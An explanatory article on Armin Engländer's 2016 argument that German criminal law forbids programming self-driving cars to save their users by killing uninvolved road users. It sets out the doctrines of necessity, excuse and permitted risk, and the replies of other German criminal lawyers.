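# Armin Engländer's 2016 article on self-driving cars and unavoidable collisions

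## What does German criminal law say about killing one person to save another?

In 2016, the German criminal lawyer Armin Engländer published "Das selbstfahrende Kraftfahrzeug und die Bewältigung dilemmatischer Situationen" ("The self-driving vehicle and how to handle dilemmas") in the *Zeitschrift für Internationale Strafrechtsdogmatik* (ZIS), a free online journal of criminal law. Engländer asks what the law allows a manufacturer to program a car to do when every possible manoeuvre will kill someone. He answers that the car may not save its user by sacrificing another road user's life, unless that person caused the danger. Mitsch (2018) quotes this answer word for word in *Die Probleme der Kollisionsfälle beim autonomen Fahren*.

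Engländer is a professor in Munich, where his chair covers criminal law and procedure and the philosophy and sociology of law. His university profile, LMU Munich's *Prof. Dr. Armin Engländer*, lists self-defence and necessity first among his research interests. He returned to necessity in 2020, when he and Till Zimmermann wrote about "rescue killings" in the Covid-19 pandemic for the *Neue Juristische Wochenschrift*, a leading German law weekly. ZIS published the car article as one of nearly 50 for its tenth anniversary. Rotsch (2018) reprinted it in *Zehn Jahre ZIS* next to a piece in which the legal philosopher Ulfrid Neumann asks whether programming cars for dilemmas is a problem of necessity at all.

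The law that Engländer applies is much older than self-driving cars, and lawyers worked out a good deal of it by thinking about trains.

### Offence, unlawfulness, culpability

German criminal lawyers assess every act in three steps. First, they ask whether it fits the statutory description of an offence, which for intentional killing is in § 212 of the Criminal Code. Second, they ask whether the act is unlawful. An act that fits the description normally is, unless the actor has a justification, such as self-defence (§ 32) or justifying necessity (§ 34). Third, they ask whether the actor is culpable, meaning whether he can personally be blamed for the unlawful act. Excuses, such as excusing necessity (§ 35), are considered at this step.

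Neither a justified killer nor an excused one is punished, but the difference matters to the victim. A justification makes the act lawful, so the people it harms have to tolerate it. An excuse only spares the actor the blame, and the act remains unlawful. Because self-defence is allowed only against unlawful attacks, the victim of an excused attack may fight back, and a bystander may help him, while the victim of a justified one may not. Mitsch, a criminal law professor in Potsdam, describes a test based on this distinction. Before calling an act justified, lawyers ask whether it would be tolerable to take the right of self-defence away from the person it is about to hurt.

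The difference between a justification and an excuse also matters for helpers. German law punishes people who aid an unlawful act even if the main actor has an excuse, so a helper needs an excuse of his own. An excuse is also a poor basis for planning, because it depends on the pressure on one person at one moment, whereas a justification establishes in advance what everyone may do. The difference therefore matters to someone who makes the decision long before any crash.

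### The switchman

The criminal lawyer Hans Welzel set out the standard case in 1951. A goods wagon has broken loose and is racing downhill towards a passenger train. If it stays on its track, it will kill a large number of people. A railway official sees this and, at the last moment, switches the wagon onto the only siding. Workers are unloading another goods wagon there, and three of them die, as the official foresaw.

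Liane Wörner, a criminal law professor in Konstanz, takes the case through the three steps in *Der Weichensteller 4.0*, a 2019 article in the same journal. In her analysis, the official has committed the offence in § 212 three times, because he knew the workers would die and threw the switch anyway. It makes no difference at this stage that he acted with regret and for the sake of others.

Self-defence cannot justify the official's act, because the workers were not attacking anyone. That leaves § 34, under which an act is lawful if it is an appropriate means of averting a present danger that cannot be averted in another way, and if the interest it saves substantially outweighs the interest it harms. The wagon was a present danger to the passengers' lives, and diverting it onto the siding was the only way to save them. But § 34 does not justify the official, because on the overwhelmingly prevailing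 view human lives cannot outweigh one another, whether one compares the kind of people (passengers against track workers) or their number (50 against 3 in Wörner's example). § 34 would have justified him if only a flock of sheep had been standing on the siding.

The word "substantially" in § 34 requires a clear surplus on the side of the people saved, so equal numbers are not enough. Wörner borrows a variant of Welzel's case from Jan Joerden, another criminal lawyer, in which five people are sitting in the runaway wagon as it heads for a munitions train, and five workers are standing on the siding. The official isn't free to choose between the two groups and has to leave the switch alone. Joerden's variant is closer to the self-driving car than Welzel's original, since the people in danger are riding in the vehicle that threatens others.

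At the third step, the official first invokes § 35. It excuses someone who commits an unlawful act to avert a danger to life, limb or liberty, but only if the danger threatens himself, a relative or another person close to him. The passengers are strangers to the official, so § 35 does not excuse him.

The remaining defence is the supra-statutory excuse, an unwritten excuse for someone who kills to save strangers in a tragic situation with no way out. The switchman is the textbook example. Wörner writes that courts and scholars both accept the excuse, though there is little case law to support it. Between 1945 and 1949, German courts tried doctors who had handed over some of their patients to the Nazi killing programme and who said they had done so to save the rest. Where the judges could not rule out that the conflict had been real, they occasionally spared the doctor from punishment, under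 a different label. The Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest criminal court, has never followed them, so an official who threw the switch today would have to rely mainly on legal scholarship.

Wörner also states an objection of principle without quite answering it. Parliament limited § 35 to the actor and the people close to him, and an unwritten excuse for saving strangers undercuts that choice. Defenders can reply that German law permits analogies that favour the accused, and that the excuse leaves the act unlawful. Under a limit taken from § 35, the excuse is unavailable to anyone who caused the danger. Wörner credits Engländer with a good example: a driver who cannot stop because he is going far too fast cannot appeal to the tragedy of his position.

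### Why he may leave the switch alone

If the official does nothing, the passengers die and he has acted lawfully. Most people find this part the hardest to accept, and it is also the part that applies most directly to cars.

A person who lets others die commits a homicide only if he had a special duty to protect them. A railway official may well have such a duty towards the passengers. Wörner grants this for the sake of argument but says that it makes no difference, because the law cannot require him to fulfil the duty by sacrificing three people who had nothing to do with the danger. The structure of § 34 leads to the same conclusion, because it allows someone to actively harm an uninvolved person only if the interest he saves substantially outweighs the one he harms. Otherwise he must refrain, as the official does when he leaves the lever alone.

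This rests on a view that what makes an act wrong depends first on duties and at most second on consequences, as Wörner describes it. She also puts it more simply, saying that the official is not supposed to play fate. She supports the view with another case from Joerden. If saving many could justify sacrificing a few, a surgeon could take the heart, lungs, kidneys and liver of a healthy person to save five patients, which hardly anyone would allow.

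English-speaking philosophers, who discuss a case much like Welzel's as the trolley problem, often treat the surgeon and the official differently. The surgeon needs the donor's body to rescue his patients, while the official's rescue would work just as well if the siding were empty. That difference does not matter under § 34. The donor and the track workers were all safe until the rescuer moved the danger onto them, and in German law this is enough to rule out a justification. This will not persuade a reader who thinks that fifty deaths are simply worse than three, and some German scholars also have doubts. Wörner reports that there is agreement on the principle, but that some colleagues have, with regret, begun to reconsider it for very lopsided numbers such as one against a hundred.

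### The official who saves himself

In a variation of this case, the wagon is heading for the official's own signal box. He has no time to get out and can survive only by sending it onto the siding, which again kills the three workers.

The first two steps have the same results as before. He killed intentionally, and § 34 does not justify him, since his life doesn't outweigh theirs any more than the passengers' lives did. But § 35 now applies, because he acted to avert a present danger to his own life and had no other way to avert it. He therefore acted without culpability, and no court will punish him. The same holds if he throws the switch because his daughter is on the train.

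Oddly, the official has a firm statutory excuse if he kills three people to save himself, but must rely on an unwritten excuse, which a court may not accept, if he kills three to save fifty strangers. This makes sense only because § 35 does not depend on which outcome is better. It contains no weighing of interests like the one in § 34, and rests largely on the idea that the law cannot blame people for failing to be heroes when their own lives are at stake. His act is still unlawful in both cases, so if one of the workers saw what he was about to do and could stop him only by shooting him, the worker would be acting in lawful self-defence.

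The excuse does not apply when a person can legally be expected to bear the danger. The statute lists two such cases: when the person caused the danger himself, and when he has a special legal position that obliges him to face it, as a firefighter does.

### The 2006 ruling on hijacked aircraft

Under the ban on weighing lives, some lives cannot outweigh others, whatever the number or qualities of the people involved. § 34 does not state this rule. Lawyers derive it from the first article of the German constitution, which declares human dignity inviolable, and the strongest legal authority for it is a court judgment about aircraft.

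A new Aviation Security Act, written with the attacks of 11 September 2001 in mind, came into force in Germany in January 2005. Its § 14(3) allowed the armed forces to shoot down a plane that hijackers meant to use as a weapon. The Federal Constitutional Court struck the provision down on 15 February 2006. In the passages that Wörner quotes, the judges objected that the state would be treating the innocent people on board as objects of an operation to rescue others, turning them into things and stripping them of their rights. They called a statute authorising this "schlechterdings unvorstellbar" (utterly inconceivable) under the guarantee of dignity. This reasoning protected the passengers and crew but not the hijackers, who had created the danger themselves.

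Criminal lawyers mostly treat the judgment as settling how to read § 34, which goes somewhat further than the court did. As Wörner notes, the judges decided only that no statute may permit the killing. They left it to criminal law whether a pilot who fired anyway could be justified or excused. One could therefore argue that the ruling restricts killing by the state and has little bearing on a private person who kills another in an emergency. A fairly strong reply is that § 34 is also a statute. If it justified the switchman, parliament would have permitted the killing of innocent people through a general clause, and the workers would have to tolerate being killed. The ruling is less of an obstacle to an excuse, since an excuse doesn't permit the act, and a pilot who shot down such a plane would be the most obvious modern candidate for one.

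### Where the danger comes from

In the cases so far, the people who died had no part in the danger. Averting a danger at the expense of such a person is called aggressive necessity, and the law allows it only within narrow limits. For example, a driver comes round a bend, finds a boulder in his lane, and can save himself only by swerving onto the pavement. He acts lawfully if he destroys a parked bicycle but unlawfully if he kills a pedestrian, though § 35 may excuse him. The case is harder if the pedestrian would only break a leg. The driver's life far outweighs the pedestrian's leg, so the weighing of interests favours the driver, but Mitsch points out that the requirement of an appropriate means might still prevent justification. He compares the textbook case of taking someone's blood by force to save a life. There too the interest saved is greater, yet many lawyers think it intolerable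 that the donor should have to submit. Others deny that the requirement adds anything to the weighing.

Defensive necessity means averting a danger at the expense of the person it comes from, and the law permits more harm in such cases. Suppose a cyclist's brakes fail on a hill, through no fault of his, and he rolls into the path of a car. The driver can avoid a deadly crash into a wall only by hitting him. The cyclist has done nothing unlawful, so the driver cannot claim self-defence. But because the danger comes from the cyclist, he must accept harm that an uninvolved pedestrian need not. The rule is modelled on § 228 of the Civil Code, which lets a person damage a dangerous thing if the damage is not disproportionate to the danger. This almost reverses the burden in § 34, because the harm may be as great as the danger it averts, or even somewhat greater. Engländer's exception for the person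 who caused the danger rests on this idea.

People in the same vehicle may not all count as the source of the danger. If a carefully driven bus threatens a pedestrian, Mitsch allows the pedestrian defensive necessity against the driver, who controls the bus, but only aggressive necessity against the passengers, who are just sitting in it.

### Permitted risk

Both forms of necessity deal with an existing danger, whereas permitted risk concerns the creation of danger. Under the doctrine of permitted risk, harm is not attributable to someone who created only a risk that society accepts for its benefits. For example, a driver may be keeping to the speed limit and watching the road when a child runs out from between two parked cars, too late for him to stop. The law does not attribute the child's death to the driver, even though he caused it.

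Germany accepts large risks in this way, yet nobody concludes that selling cars is a form of homicide. Schuster (2016), in *Das Dilemma-Problem aus Sicht der Automobilhersteller*, a conference talk on the dilemma from the carmakers' side, counted 3,475 road deaths in 2015, compared with 589 victims of murder and manslaughter.

Lawyers have not settled where in the three steps the doctrine belongs. Some use it at the first step to deny that the harm is the actor's work, while Wörner also finds it behind certain justifications, such as a citizen's power to arrest someone caught in the act. There is less doubt that it protects people who take a general risk with due care and do not know whom, if anyone, they will harm. It does not protect a driver who sees a pedestrian and steers at him, however safely he drove before. A programmer who writes a rule for a collision that may never happen resembles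 both the careful driver and the switchman, and German criminal lawyers disagree about which resemblance should count.

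## What does Engländer say a manufacturer may program?

Engländer begins with a case that the legal scholar Josef Kohler published in 1915. A driver is too close to a group of people to stop. He can still steer, but he will kill someone whichever way he goes. The case predates Welzel's switchman case by 36 years, and Wörner credits Engländer with rediscovering it.

Kohler's driver and the railway switchman face nearly the same choice, but the switchman is an outsider. If he leaves the lever alone, a wagon he did not set in motion kills the passengers. Kohler's driver can't withdraw in this way, because he is driving the car that will kill the group if he holds the wheel straight. A manufacturer is more like the driver than the switchman, since its own product hits someone whether or not the software steers.

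German law still distinguishes between a driver who holds the wheel straight and one who turns it. As with the switchman, § 34 does not justify the driver if he turns towards someone who was safe, however many people are in front of the car. If he turns anyway to spare the group, he can rely on the supra-statutory excuse, at least on the prevailing view. Wörner applies it to a driver who runs over a mother and her child to spare five teenagers.

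Engländer denies this excuse to a driver who could have stopped if he had not been going far too fast. Suppose, for illustration, that the group is 40 metres away in a town with a speed limit of 50 km/h. With a reaction time of one second and hard braking on a dry road (8 m/s²), a driver at 50 km/h stops after about 26 metres and hits nobody. A driver at 80 km/h needs about 53 metres. He is in as desperate a position as a careful driver would be, but his speeding caused the danger. If he steers at one person to spare the rest, he kills intentionally and has no excuse. If the group had appeared only 15 metres ahead, he could fairly reply that he would not have been able to stop at 50 km/h either, so his speeding did not cause the danger.

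### From the occupant to the manufacturer

Nobody in a self-driving car is in the position of Kohler's driver. Engländer considers the occupant, who started the car but does not steer it. An excuse requires an act, and the occupant does nothing at the moment of the crash. He only set off on an ordinary journey in a car he was allowed to use, which is hard to see as a homicide. This changes if he can still override the system. Wörner notes that users then have duties to watch the car and sometimes to take over, depending on how far the driving is automated.

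That leaves the people who decided how the car would react. They decided this perhaps years before the collision, and they are not in danger themselves. Engländer first asks whether § 34 can justify their decision.

§ 34 requires a present danger. Mitsch cites Engländer for the view that this danger exists as soon as the car meets an obstacle that could kill its occupants and that it can avoid only by injuring or killing someone else. On this view, the danger arises at the time of the crash, long after the programmer has finished his work. One can defend this by comparing the software to a trap, which one judges by the conditions when it snaps rather than when someone sets it. Several other criminal lawyers think the gap in time is a serious problem.

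Even if there is a present danger, the justification fails at the weighing of interests. Wörner names Joerden and Engländer as the main defenders of applying the switchman solution to programmers. She also lists Engländer among those who refuse to reconsider the ban on weighing lives, even when far more people would be saved than killed. If both positions are right, a manufacturer that programs a car to steer at a bystander is no more justified than the switchman who throws the switch. The bystander's life does not count for less because the car's user is a customer or because the car holds several people.

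### A general way out through permitted risk

Some criminal lawyers want to avoid this result by treating the whole problem as one of permitted risk. The best known is Eric Hilgendorf, who appeared as an expert before a committee of the Bavarian state parliament in October 2015. According to Wörner, they argue that automated cars will greatly reduce accidents, which benefits everyone on the road, and that the remaining danger to any one person is very small. They conclude that if someone is nevertheless killed, the law need not attribute the death to the car's makers.

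The proposal is attractive because it takes into account that the programmer doesn't know who will die, or whether anyone will. It would also cover every dilemma, including those in which § 34 cannot justify what the car does. Mitsch thinks the proposal is correct, but he cites Engländer (p. 612) among its opponents.

The opposition is consistent with Engländer's view of the switchman. Suppose a manufacturer sells a million cars and expects that only one will ever steer at a pedestrian to save its user. The risk to any particular pedestrian is tiny. But the manufacturer wrote the rule for this situation and the car follows it, so the killing is not an accident, even though it is rare. By contrast, a careful driver who hits a child who suddenly runs out never adopted a plan to do so.

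Hilgendorf's side can reasonably answer that a rule for millions of journeys differs from a decision about two people one can see. If the rule lowers everyone's risk of dying, each pedestrian might agree to it in advance. Engländer's position depends on rejecting this argument. He holds that the benefit to pedestrians in general cannot justify what the car does to the one pedestrian it hits.

### No excuse either

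Engländer then rejects an excuse under § 35, because the buyers of a car are strangers to its manufacturer. Mitsch cites Engländer (p. 616) as one of several authors who emphasize this point. Even an engineer who later rides in one of the cars himself, or lends it to his daughter, was not averting a danger to anyone when he wrote the code.

Wörner explains that the supra-statutory excuse does not help the programmer, even though it covers the rescue of strangers. It is meant for someone who acts under extreme psychological pressure in a tragic situation, whereas a programmer works calmly and in advance on a crash he only imagines, and has time to ask a lawyer.

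The manufacturer also cannot rely on the excuse that § 35 gives a human driver who swerves to save his own life. Even if Engländer were wrong about this and a court excused the manufacturer, his main conclusion would still hold, because what a manufacturer may program depends on whether the programming is justified.

### Permitted risk for the car that stays in its lane

If a manufacturer follows this reasoning and never lets its cars swerve into bystanders, some of its cars will stay in their lane and kill the people inside or in front of them. The manufacturer knew this when it sold the cars, which raises the question of whether it is responsible for those deaths.

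Here Engländer does rely on permitted risk. Wörner cites him (p. 617) for using the doctrine to protect a manufacturer whose car does not swerve because swerving would kill uninvolved people. According to her, his reason is that automated driving makes the roads safer for everyone, and that this is too much to give up merely because programmed cars will still sometimes hurt their users or others.

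Engländer rejects permitted risk as grounds for moving a deadly danger onto someone who was safe, but accepts it for deaths that still occur when the car does not redirect the danger in this way. The safety gain therefore protects the manufacturer when the car drives into the obstacle, but not when it steers at a pedestrian. Mitsch is right to list Engländer as an opponent of permitted risk, and Wörner is also right that Engländer relies on it.

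Wörner believes Engländer doesn't need the doctrine even there, because not programming the swerve is already the lawful alternative, just as the official may lawfully leave the switch alone. Kohler's driver suggests why Engländer might still want it. The official had nothing to do with the runaway wagon, but the manufacturer designed, built and sold the car that is about to crash. It is odd to say that the manufacturer merely did nothing, so a further reason for not holding it responsible for the death seems useful.

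Permitted risk protects a manufacturer only if it has taken due care. Wörner describes a fatal crash in 2016 in which Tesla's Autopilot mistook a white lorry trailer for an advertising sign hanging higher up, and the car tried to drive underneath it. Nobody had programmed a choice between lives in that case. A court would have to ask whether the manufacturer had designed and tested the system carefully enough. If it had not, a correct rule for dilemmas would not help it.

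### The duty and its exception

Engländer concludes (p. 618) that the manufacturer has a legal duty to program the vehicle so that it does not avert a danger to its user's life by killing another road user. In his view, an exception may be possible only if that other person caused the danger, under the principles of defensive necessity.

To fulfil the duty, a manufacturer has to make the car check whether someone is in the way before it swerves, and rule out that path if the manoeuvre would kill them. Leaving out a special command to sacrifice pedestrians is not enough, because a car programmed only to avoid obstacles will steer into whatever free space its software finds, and it may register a person there as a smaller obstacle than a lorry.

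Engländer writes of the exception only that a different result "kommt ... in Betracht" (comes into consideration), which is weaker than saying that the car may always save its user from a person who caused the danger. Defensive necessity still involves comparing the harm on both sides. The exception does not require the other person to be at fault, since Engländer's word "Gefahrurheber" means only the originator of the danger.

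### An illustrative case

An invented case shows what the conclusion requires. A self-driving car carrying only its user comes round a bend at a legal speed and meets a tree that a storm has just blown across the road. The car can't stop in time, and hitting the tree would kill the user. The car can avoid the tree only by driving over a footpath, where it would kill a pedestrian.

Under Engländer's rule, the car has to brake as hard as it can and hit the tree. Permitted risk protects the manufacturer from responsibility for the user's death if it built the car with due care. If the user had been driving an ordinary car, he could have swerved, killed the pedestrian and gone unpunished under § 35. In this situation, the self-driving car gives him a worse chance of survival than he might have had driving himself. He may still be much safer overall if the car avoids enough of the crashes he would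 have caused.

**The pedestrian caused the danger.** Suppose there was no storm and the pedestrian had carelessly felled the tree a minute earlier. He then caused the danger, so the exception can apply, and the manufacturer might be allowed to let the car swerve to save its user. The case is a little unusual because the danger comes from the tree, and the pedestrian only brought it about.

The case is simpler if there is no tree and the pedestrian runs into the car's lane. The car can avoid hitting him only by driving off a bridge, which would kill its user. The danger comes directly from the pedestrian, so defensive necessity may allow the car to stay in its lane. But the pedestrian could be a drunk adult or a four-year-old chasing a ball. Both would have caused the danger, and Engländer's conclusion does not distinguish between them. A judge could give the child more protection when comparing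 the harms, but a programmer would need to know in advance how much more, and his conclusion includes no figure or rule.

If the swerve would only break the pedestrian's leg, the duty as Engländer states it does not apply, because saving the user would not kill anyone. The general rule in § 34 then applies, as it would for a human driver. The swerve is probably lawful under that rule, subject to Mitsch's doubt about whether it is an appropriate means.

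Real software would rarely know that the injury will be a broken leg. It might estimate a 90 per cent probability that the tree will kill the user and a 5 per cent probability that the swerve will kill the pedestrian. Engländer's conclusion does not include a threshold for how likely the pedestrian's death must be before the swerve counts as a rescue at the cost of another person's life. The duty would forbid nearly every evasive manoeuvre near people if any risk of death counted, and almost nothing if only certain death did. The criminal lawyer Volker Erb, whom Mitsch quotes, counts the likelihood of harm on each side among the factors in the weighing under § 34, so the answer must lie somewhere in between.

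**There are more people on one side.** If four people are in the car and one is on the footpath, the car still hits the tree, and four people die where one could have. The same holds for a coach with 50 passengers. Engländer is only applying the ban on weighing lives, so a reader who finds this result unacceptable is objecting to the ban itself. If one person is in the car and four are on the footpath, the car also hits the tree, and someone who simply counted lives would agree.

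Numbers can also differ between two groups outside the car, as in Kohler's case. In Wörner's version, the five teenagers run into the road, there is oncoming traffic, and the car could avoid the teenagers only by turning right and killing the mother and child. Engländer's stated duty concerns a danger to the car's own user, who is not at risk here. By his reasoning, though, the car must still brake and stay in its lane, even if it kills all five, because turning would move the danger onto two people who were safe.

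All these answers assume that the car can stay on its course. If the road ends at a T-junction and the brakes have failed, the car may have to turn either left towards one pedestrian or right towards two. All three pedestrians are already in danger, and the car can no longer follow the instruction "don't swerve". A choice between people inside the car is just as difficult. If the car can turn slightly before hitting the tree, the direction it turns could determine whether the impact kills the user in the front or a passenger in the back. The duty protects "another road user", and it is doubtful whether that includes someone in the same car.

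## How have other German criminal lawyers answered him?

Two of the replies, by Mitsch and Wörner, address Engländer by name. Mitsch objects to his exception for people who caused the danger, while Wörner rejects his use of permitted risk but shares his main conclusion. The other lawyers are relevant mainly for their conclusions. *Autonome Systeme und neue Mobilität* (Hilgendorf 2017) includes a debate between Joerden, who ends up close to Engländer, and Schuster, who had presented the carmakers' side before Engländer's article appeared. *Notstandsrecht für selbstfahrende Autos?* (Weigend 2017), published in the same journal as Engländer's article, defends a solution that would leave the manufacturer free to choose.

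### Is the programmer in the switchman's position?

In Hilgendorf's volume, Joerden imagines a car carrying five people that rolls out of a garage exit too late for a self-driving car to stop. The self-driving car could steer onto the footpath, but a child is playing there. A human driver would have to stay on the road, and Joerden thinks the software must do whatever a human driver could lawfully do. He turns to Engländer's case, in which the car could save its own passenger by killing a pedestrian, only at the end. He calls that swerve unlawful too, but wonders whether anyone would buy the car if the dealer had to explain this.

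Schuster replies that the switchman's case depends on three principles, only one of which carries over to programming a self-driving car. He accepts the first, that all lives have equal rank. The second is that the law protects a secure position, such as standing on a quiet siding, more strongly than a mere prospect of rescue. But nobody holds a secure position yet when the programmer writes the code, and the same person might later be the lone pedestrian or one of the group on the road. The third is that killing by an act is worse than letting someone die. Schuster points out that the programmer acts in every variant, because "brake and don't steer" is also a command.

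He adds that, before people know where they will be in a collision, it is better for everyone if cars spare larger groups. Suppose six people know that five of them will be on the road and one on the footpath, but not who will be where. Each has a five in six chance of dying if the car stays on the road and a one in six chance if it swerves, so all of them have a reason to prefer the swerve. On his slides, Schuster leaves open whether this is enough to stop the law from attributing the death to the programmer.

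This argument is much stronger against the ban on weighing lives than against the duty Engländer formulates. If a car saves its only occupant by killing one pedestrian, one person dies either way. Programming the car to swerve shifts risk from occupants to pedestrians without reducing the total. Schuster says that manufacturers would like to give occupants some preference, but he acknowledges in Hilgendorf's volume that this would help them sell cars.

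Hilgendorf draws a stronger conclusion from the difference between the switchman and the programmer. In Wörner's summary of this line of thought, the switchman only applies rules in an emergency, while the programmer makes rules that reduce risk for everyone. Minimising harm is part of making such rules, so the programmer may even be justified.

Wörner accepts that the programmer doesn't know the victims and is under no pressure, but she denies that this gives him any power over the law. He still applies it, just as the switchman does, and only parliament could permit him to sacrifice a few people for many. The Constitutional Court struck down parliament's attempt to permit something comparable with hijacked aircraft, so a carmaker can hardly give itself such permission.

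Joerden answers the point about unknown victims with the example of someone who plants a time bomb, who cannot defend himself by saying that he didn't know who would walk past. The example works against ignorance as a defence, but it doesn't answer the argument from lower risk, because a bomber doesn't make the street safer for anyone. The philosophers Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin had made that argument by comparing the programming to a vaccination campaign, which also harms a few unknown people. Joerden replies in Hilgendorf's volume that nobody designs a vaccine to pick out and kill one person under set conditions in order to save others. He also asks why people who care so much about lowering everyone's risk don't start with speed limits.

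Mitsch finds a different problem with treating the programmer like someone in an emergency. While the programmer is working, there is no present danger to avert, and his work creates one for the people the car will later steer towards. Mitsch also asks why the danger "cannot be averted in another way", as § 34 requires, when the manufacturer could decide not to sell the car. And a justification normally requires the actor to have perceived the real danger, whereas a programmer has only imagined one.

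If these points exclude § 34 altogether, the programmer would lack this justification even for a swerve that breaks a pedestrian's leg to save the user's life, which is a broader conclusion than Engländer needs. Mitsch doesn't claim that they exclude it altogether, and mainly wants his colleagues to explain how the requirements fit. He raises a similar question about attempts. If unlawful programming can be intentional homicide, it should become attempted homicide at some point before any crash, but nobody has said whether that happens when the programmer finishes the code or when the car starts moving.

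The programmer's distance from the crash also weakens the legal position of the person in front of the car. In an example from Mitsch, a self-driving car is heading for an unconscious man and could avoid him only by killing pedestrians on either side. A lorry driver sees this, rams the car and kills its passengers. The lorry driver can escape punishment for homicide only if he was defending the man against an unlawful human attack. But the passengers were doing nothing, as they were entitled to, since such cars are largely meant to let people read or sleep. Mitsch concludes that self-driving cars take away a right of self-defence that people have against careless drivers. This could be a reason to impose a strict duty on manufacturers.

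### Do two duties not to kill collide?

If a lifeguard can reach only one of two drowning swimmers, German law lets him choose, because nobody can be obliged to do the impossible. Lawyers call this a collision of duties. The accepted cases involve two duties to act, but Weigend extends the idea to duties not to act. As Wörner reports his argument, the ban on killing forbids the programmer to make the car kill the people ahead of it, and equally forbids him to make it run over a passer-by. He cannot obey both prohibitions, so either choice is lawful, and a random generator may decide. If this also applies when the car's own user is at risk, the duty Engländer argues for disappears, and the manufacturer may choose to save its customer.

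Wörner tests the argument on her example of five teenagers whom the car can spare only by killing a mother and child. She agrees that the programmer may not program the car to kill any of the seven. But she thinks these prohibitions don't conflict, because he can obey all of them at once by not programming a killing. To save the teenagers, he has to actively give the car commands such as "brake fully" or "swerve", and in this situation "swerve right" amounts to "kill the mother and child". The conflict is therefore between a duty to rescue and a duty not to kill, and when the lives are of equal rank, the duty not to kill takes priority.

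Joerden reaches the same result in Hilgendorf's volume, using the case of a driver who finds himself going the wrong way on a motorway. The driver seems to be forbidden to drive on, stop, turn round, reverse or leave the road. Joerden observes that doing nothing satisfies all of these prohibitions except the first. To obey that one, the driver has to take his foot off the accelerator and apply the brake, so it is really a duty to act.

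Schuster believes that prohibitions can conflict, though rarely. If the road authority made a mistake, four one-way streets might all lead into the same junction, and a driver who arrived there would have to break a rule to get out. In the crush at the 2010 Love Parade, a music festival in Duisburg, someone pushed forward by the crowd might have had to step on one fallen person or another. Schuster acknowledges a weakness in his comparison, because the programmer, unlike the person in the crowd, could refuse the work. He replies that if programmers refused, as many people would keep dying on German roads as before. But self-driving cars would not prevent all of those deaths, and a manufacturer can build the car without programming it to swerve into bystanders.

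Wörner and Joerden have the better argument where the car will stay on its course unless something makes it turn. This covers the fallen tree and the pedestrian on the footpath, which are central to Engländer's article. It is less clear that their argument covers every road. In Hilgendorf's volume, Schuster asks what "straight ahead" means in a bend, where the car could follow its lane or continue under its own momentum into a field. In the T-junction case, where the brakes have failed, Weigend's solution seems more sensible than a rule that forbids both turns.

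Not everyone who accepts a collision of duties wants a random generator. Joerden would let chance decide between two patients who need the same donor heart, because giving it to either is lawful. He rejects using chance where one of the options is unlawful, and compares that to letting a computer choose at random between driving through town at 50 km/h and at 100 km/h. Schuster, also in Hilgendorf's volume, has more practical doubts. A computer needs some outside physical process to produce truly random numbers, and the result would resemble the unpredictable reaction of a human driver without being any better.

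Schuster would rather have programmers use this freedom to save as many people as possible. He cites six surveys by French and American researchers, in which the 1,928 participants broadly approved of this approach. He would also consider giving priority to children and counting it against people if they caused the danger themselves. Wörner objects to moving from duties to results at all. She argues that if a programmer may choose freely between two groups because he is rescuing someone either way, the switchman may do so too, and could lawfully send a wagon carrying five people into five track workers. She thinks anyone who wants this should argue openly against the foundations of the law.

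### Can a car apply defensive necessity?

Engländer's exception allows a different result if the other road user caused the danger. Mitsch quotes the passage and says he sees no sign in it that Engländer realised a car would have to recognise who is responsible. Mitsch considers this the most serious gap in the debate as a whole.

He supports the criticism by quoting Weigend and Erb. Weigend imagines a person standing in the car's path, who may be there because he is drunk, because his heart has suddenly failed or because he is a police officer on duty. The car's sensors will hardly be able to tell which. Erb argues that weighing interests under § 34 includes judging how far each person is responsible for the situation. A computer able to do that could in principle replace judges and prosecutors, which Erb called "völlig utopisch" (completely utopian) in 2017.

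Erb's prediction looks much less certain today than it did then. But even software that could reason like a good judge would have only a fraction of a second to do so, and only the data the car had recorded. It could not take into account, for example, that a pedestrian had felled the tree around the bend a minute earlier, because the car would have no record of it.

Weigend's examples are a little less damaging than Mitsch suggests. Since fault is not needed, the drunk and the man with heart failure may both count as sources of the danger. To apply Engländer's exception in its simplest form, the car would need to detect who moved into whose path, which sensors can often record. A court considers the degree of responsibility when it decides how much harm the person has to accept, and that would be much harder for the car to determine.

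Mitsch's objection does not refute the legal rule, which can be correct even if a machine often lacks the facts to apply it. Courts can still use the rule afterwards to judge what the manufacturer did. The exception also permits something without requiring it, so a manufacturer that cannot identify the source of a danger can program the car to treat everyone outside it as uninvolved and still comply with Engländer's duty. Some users will then die whom the car could lawfully have saved. The objection does show that the exception may be of little use in software, which is a serious criticism of an article about what to program.

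The same difficulty affects other parts of the law. Mitsch describes a car that can pass an obstacle only by hitting a four-year-old on one side or the child's mother on the other. The mother realises this and waves for the car to hit her. Mitsch would regard injuring her as justified by her consent. Consent alone does not make a killing lawful, but he would regard killing her as justified by consent and necessity together. A human driver might understand her gesture, but he doubts that the car would. It also could not tell whether a man pointing a gun at someone across the road is a robber or a police officer making an arrest. If he is a robber, running him over might be lawful defence of his victim.

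Human drivers would miss much of this too, so a car that cannot read the mother's gesture may do no worse than most people would. Schuster says in Hilgendorf's volume that a driver in such a crash has hardly any time to think and usually reacts by reflex. But a driver's split-second mistake is easier to excuse in law than a rule that a company has had years to consider.

### How far does permitted risk reach?

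Hilgendorf wants permitted risk to cover every dilemma. Mitsch counts Susanne Beck, Schuster, Hörnle and Wohlers among those who side with Hilgendorf, and lists Erb, Joerden, and Sander and Hollering with Engländer as opponents.

In Hilgendorf's volume, Joerden explains his opposition with a textbook case. A firefighter on the fifth floor of a burning house throws a child out of the window because the fall is the child's only chance of survival, though a small one. The child dies. Many lawyers regard this as a permitted risk, but the firefighter took it for the child's own sake, whereas a car that swerves onto a footpath kills one person for the sake of others. Joerden also doubts that the doctrine of permitted risk, which some lawyers confine to negligence, can help a programmer who knows that his rule may kill and accepts this.

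In Wörner's examples of acts that the doctrine does justify, the actor could not establish the true facts, had to act anyway, and had a good reason that the ordinary rules failed to take into account. A programmer doesn't know the facts of a future crash either. But his only reason for programming the swerve is that he would like a way out of the dilemma, and she finds nothing unsatisfactory in the ordinary rules forbidding this way out.

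Wörner does accept permitted risk for errors that remain after correct programming. For example, the car may wrongly conclude that it is in a dilemma, or overlook a free lane. She expects such errors to be more common than real dilemmas. A court would first ask whether the programmer could have avoided the error, and permitted risk could then rule out liability. She says Engländer's reasoning about the safety gain is correct for these cases, but that he is wrong to apply it to the dilemma itself as well. The disagreement makes little practical difference, because on either view only a careful manufacturer is protected from punishment.

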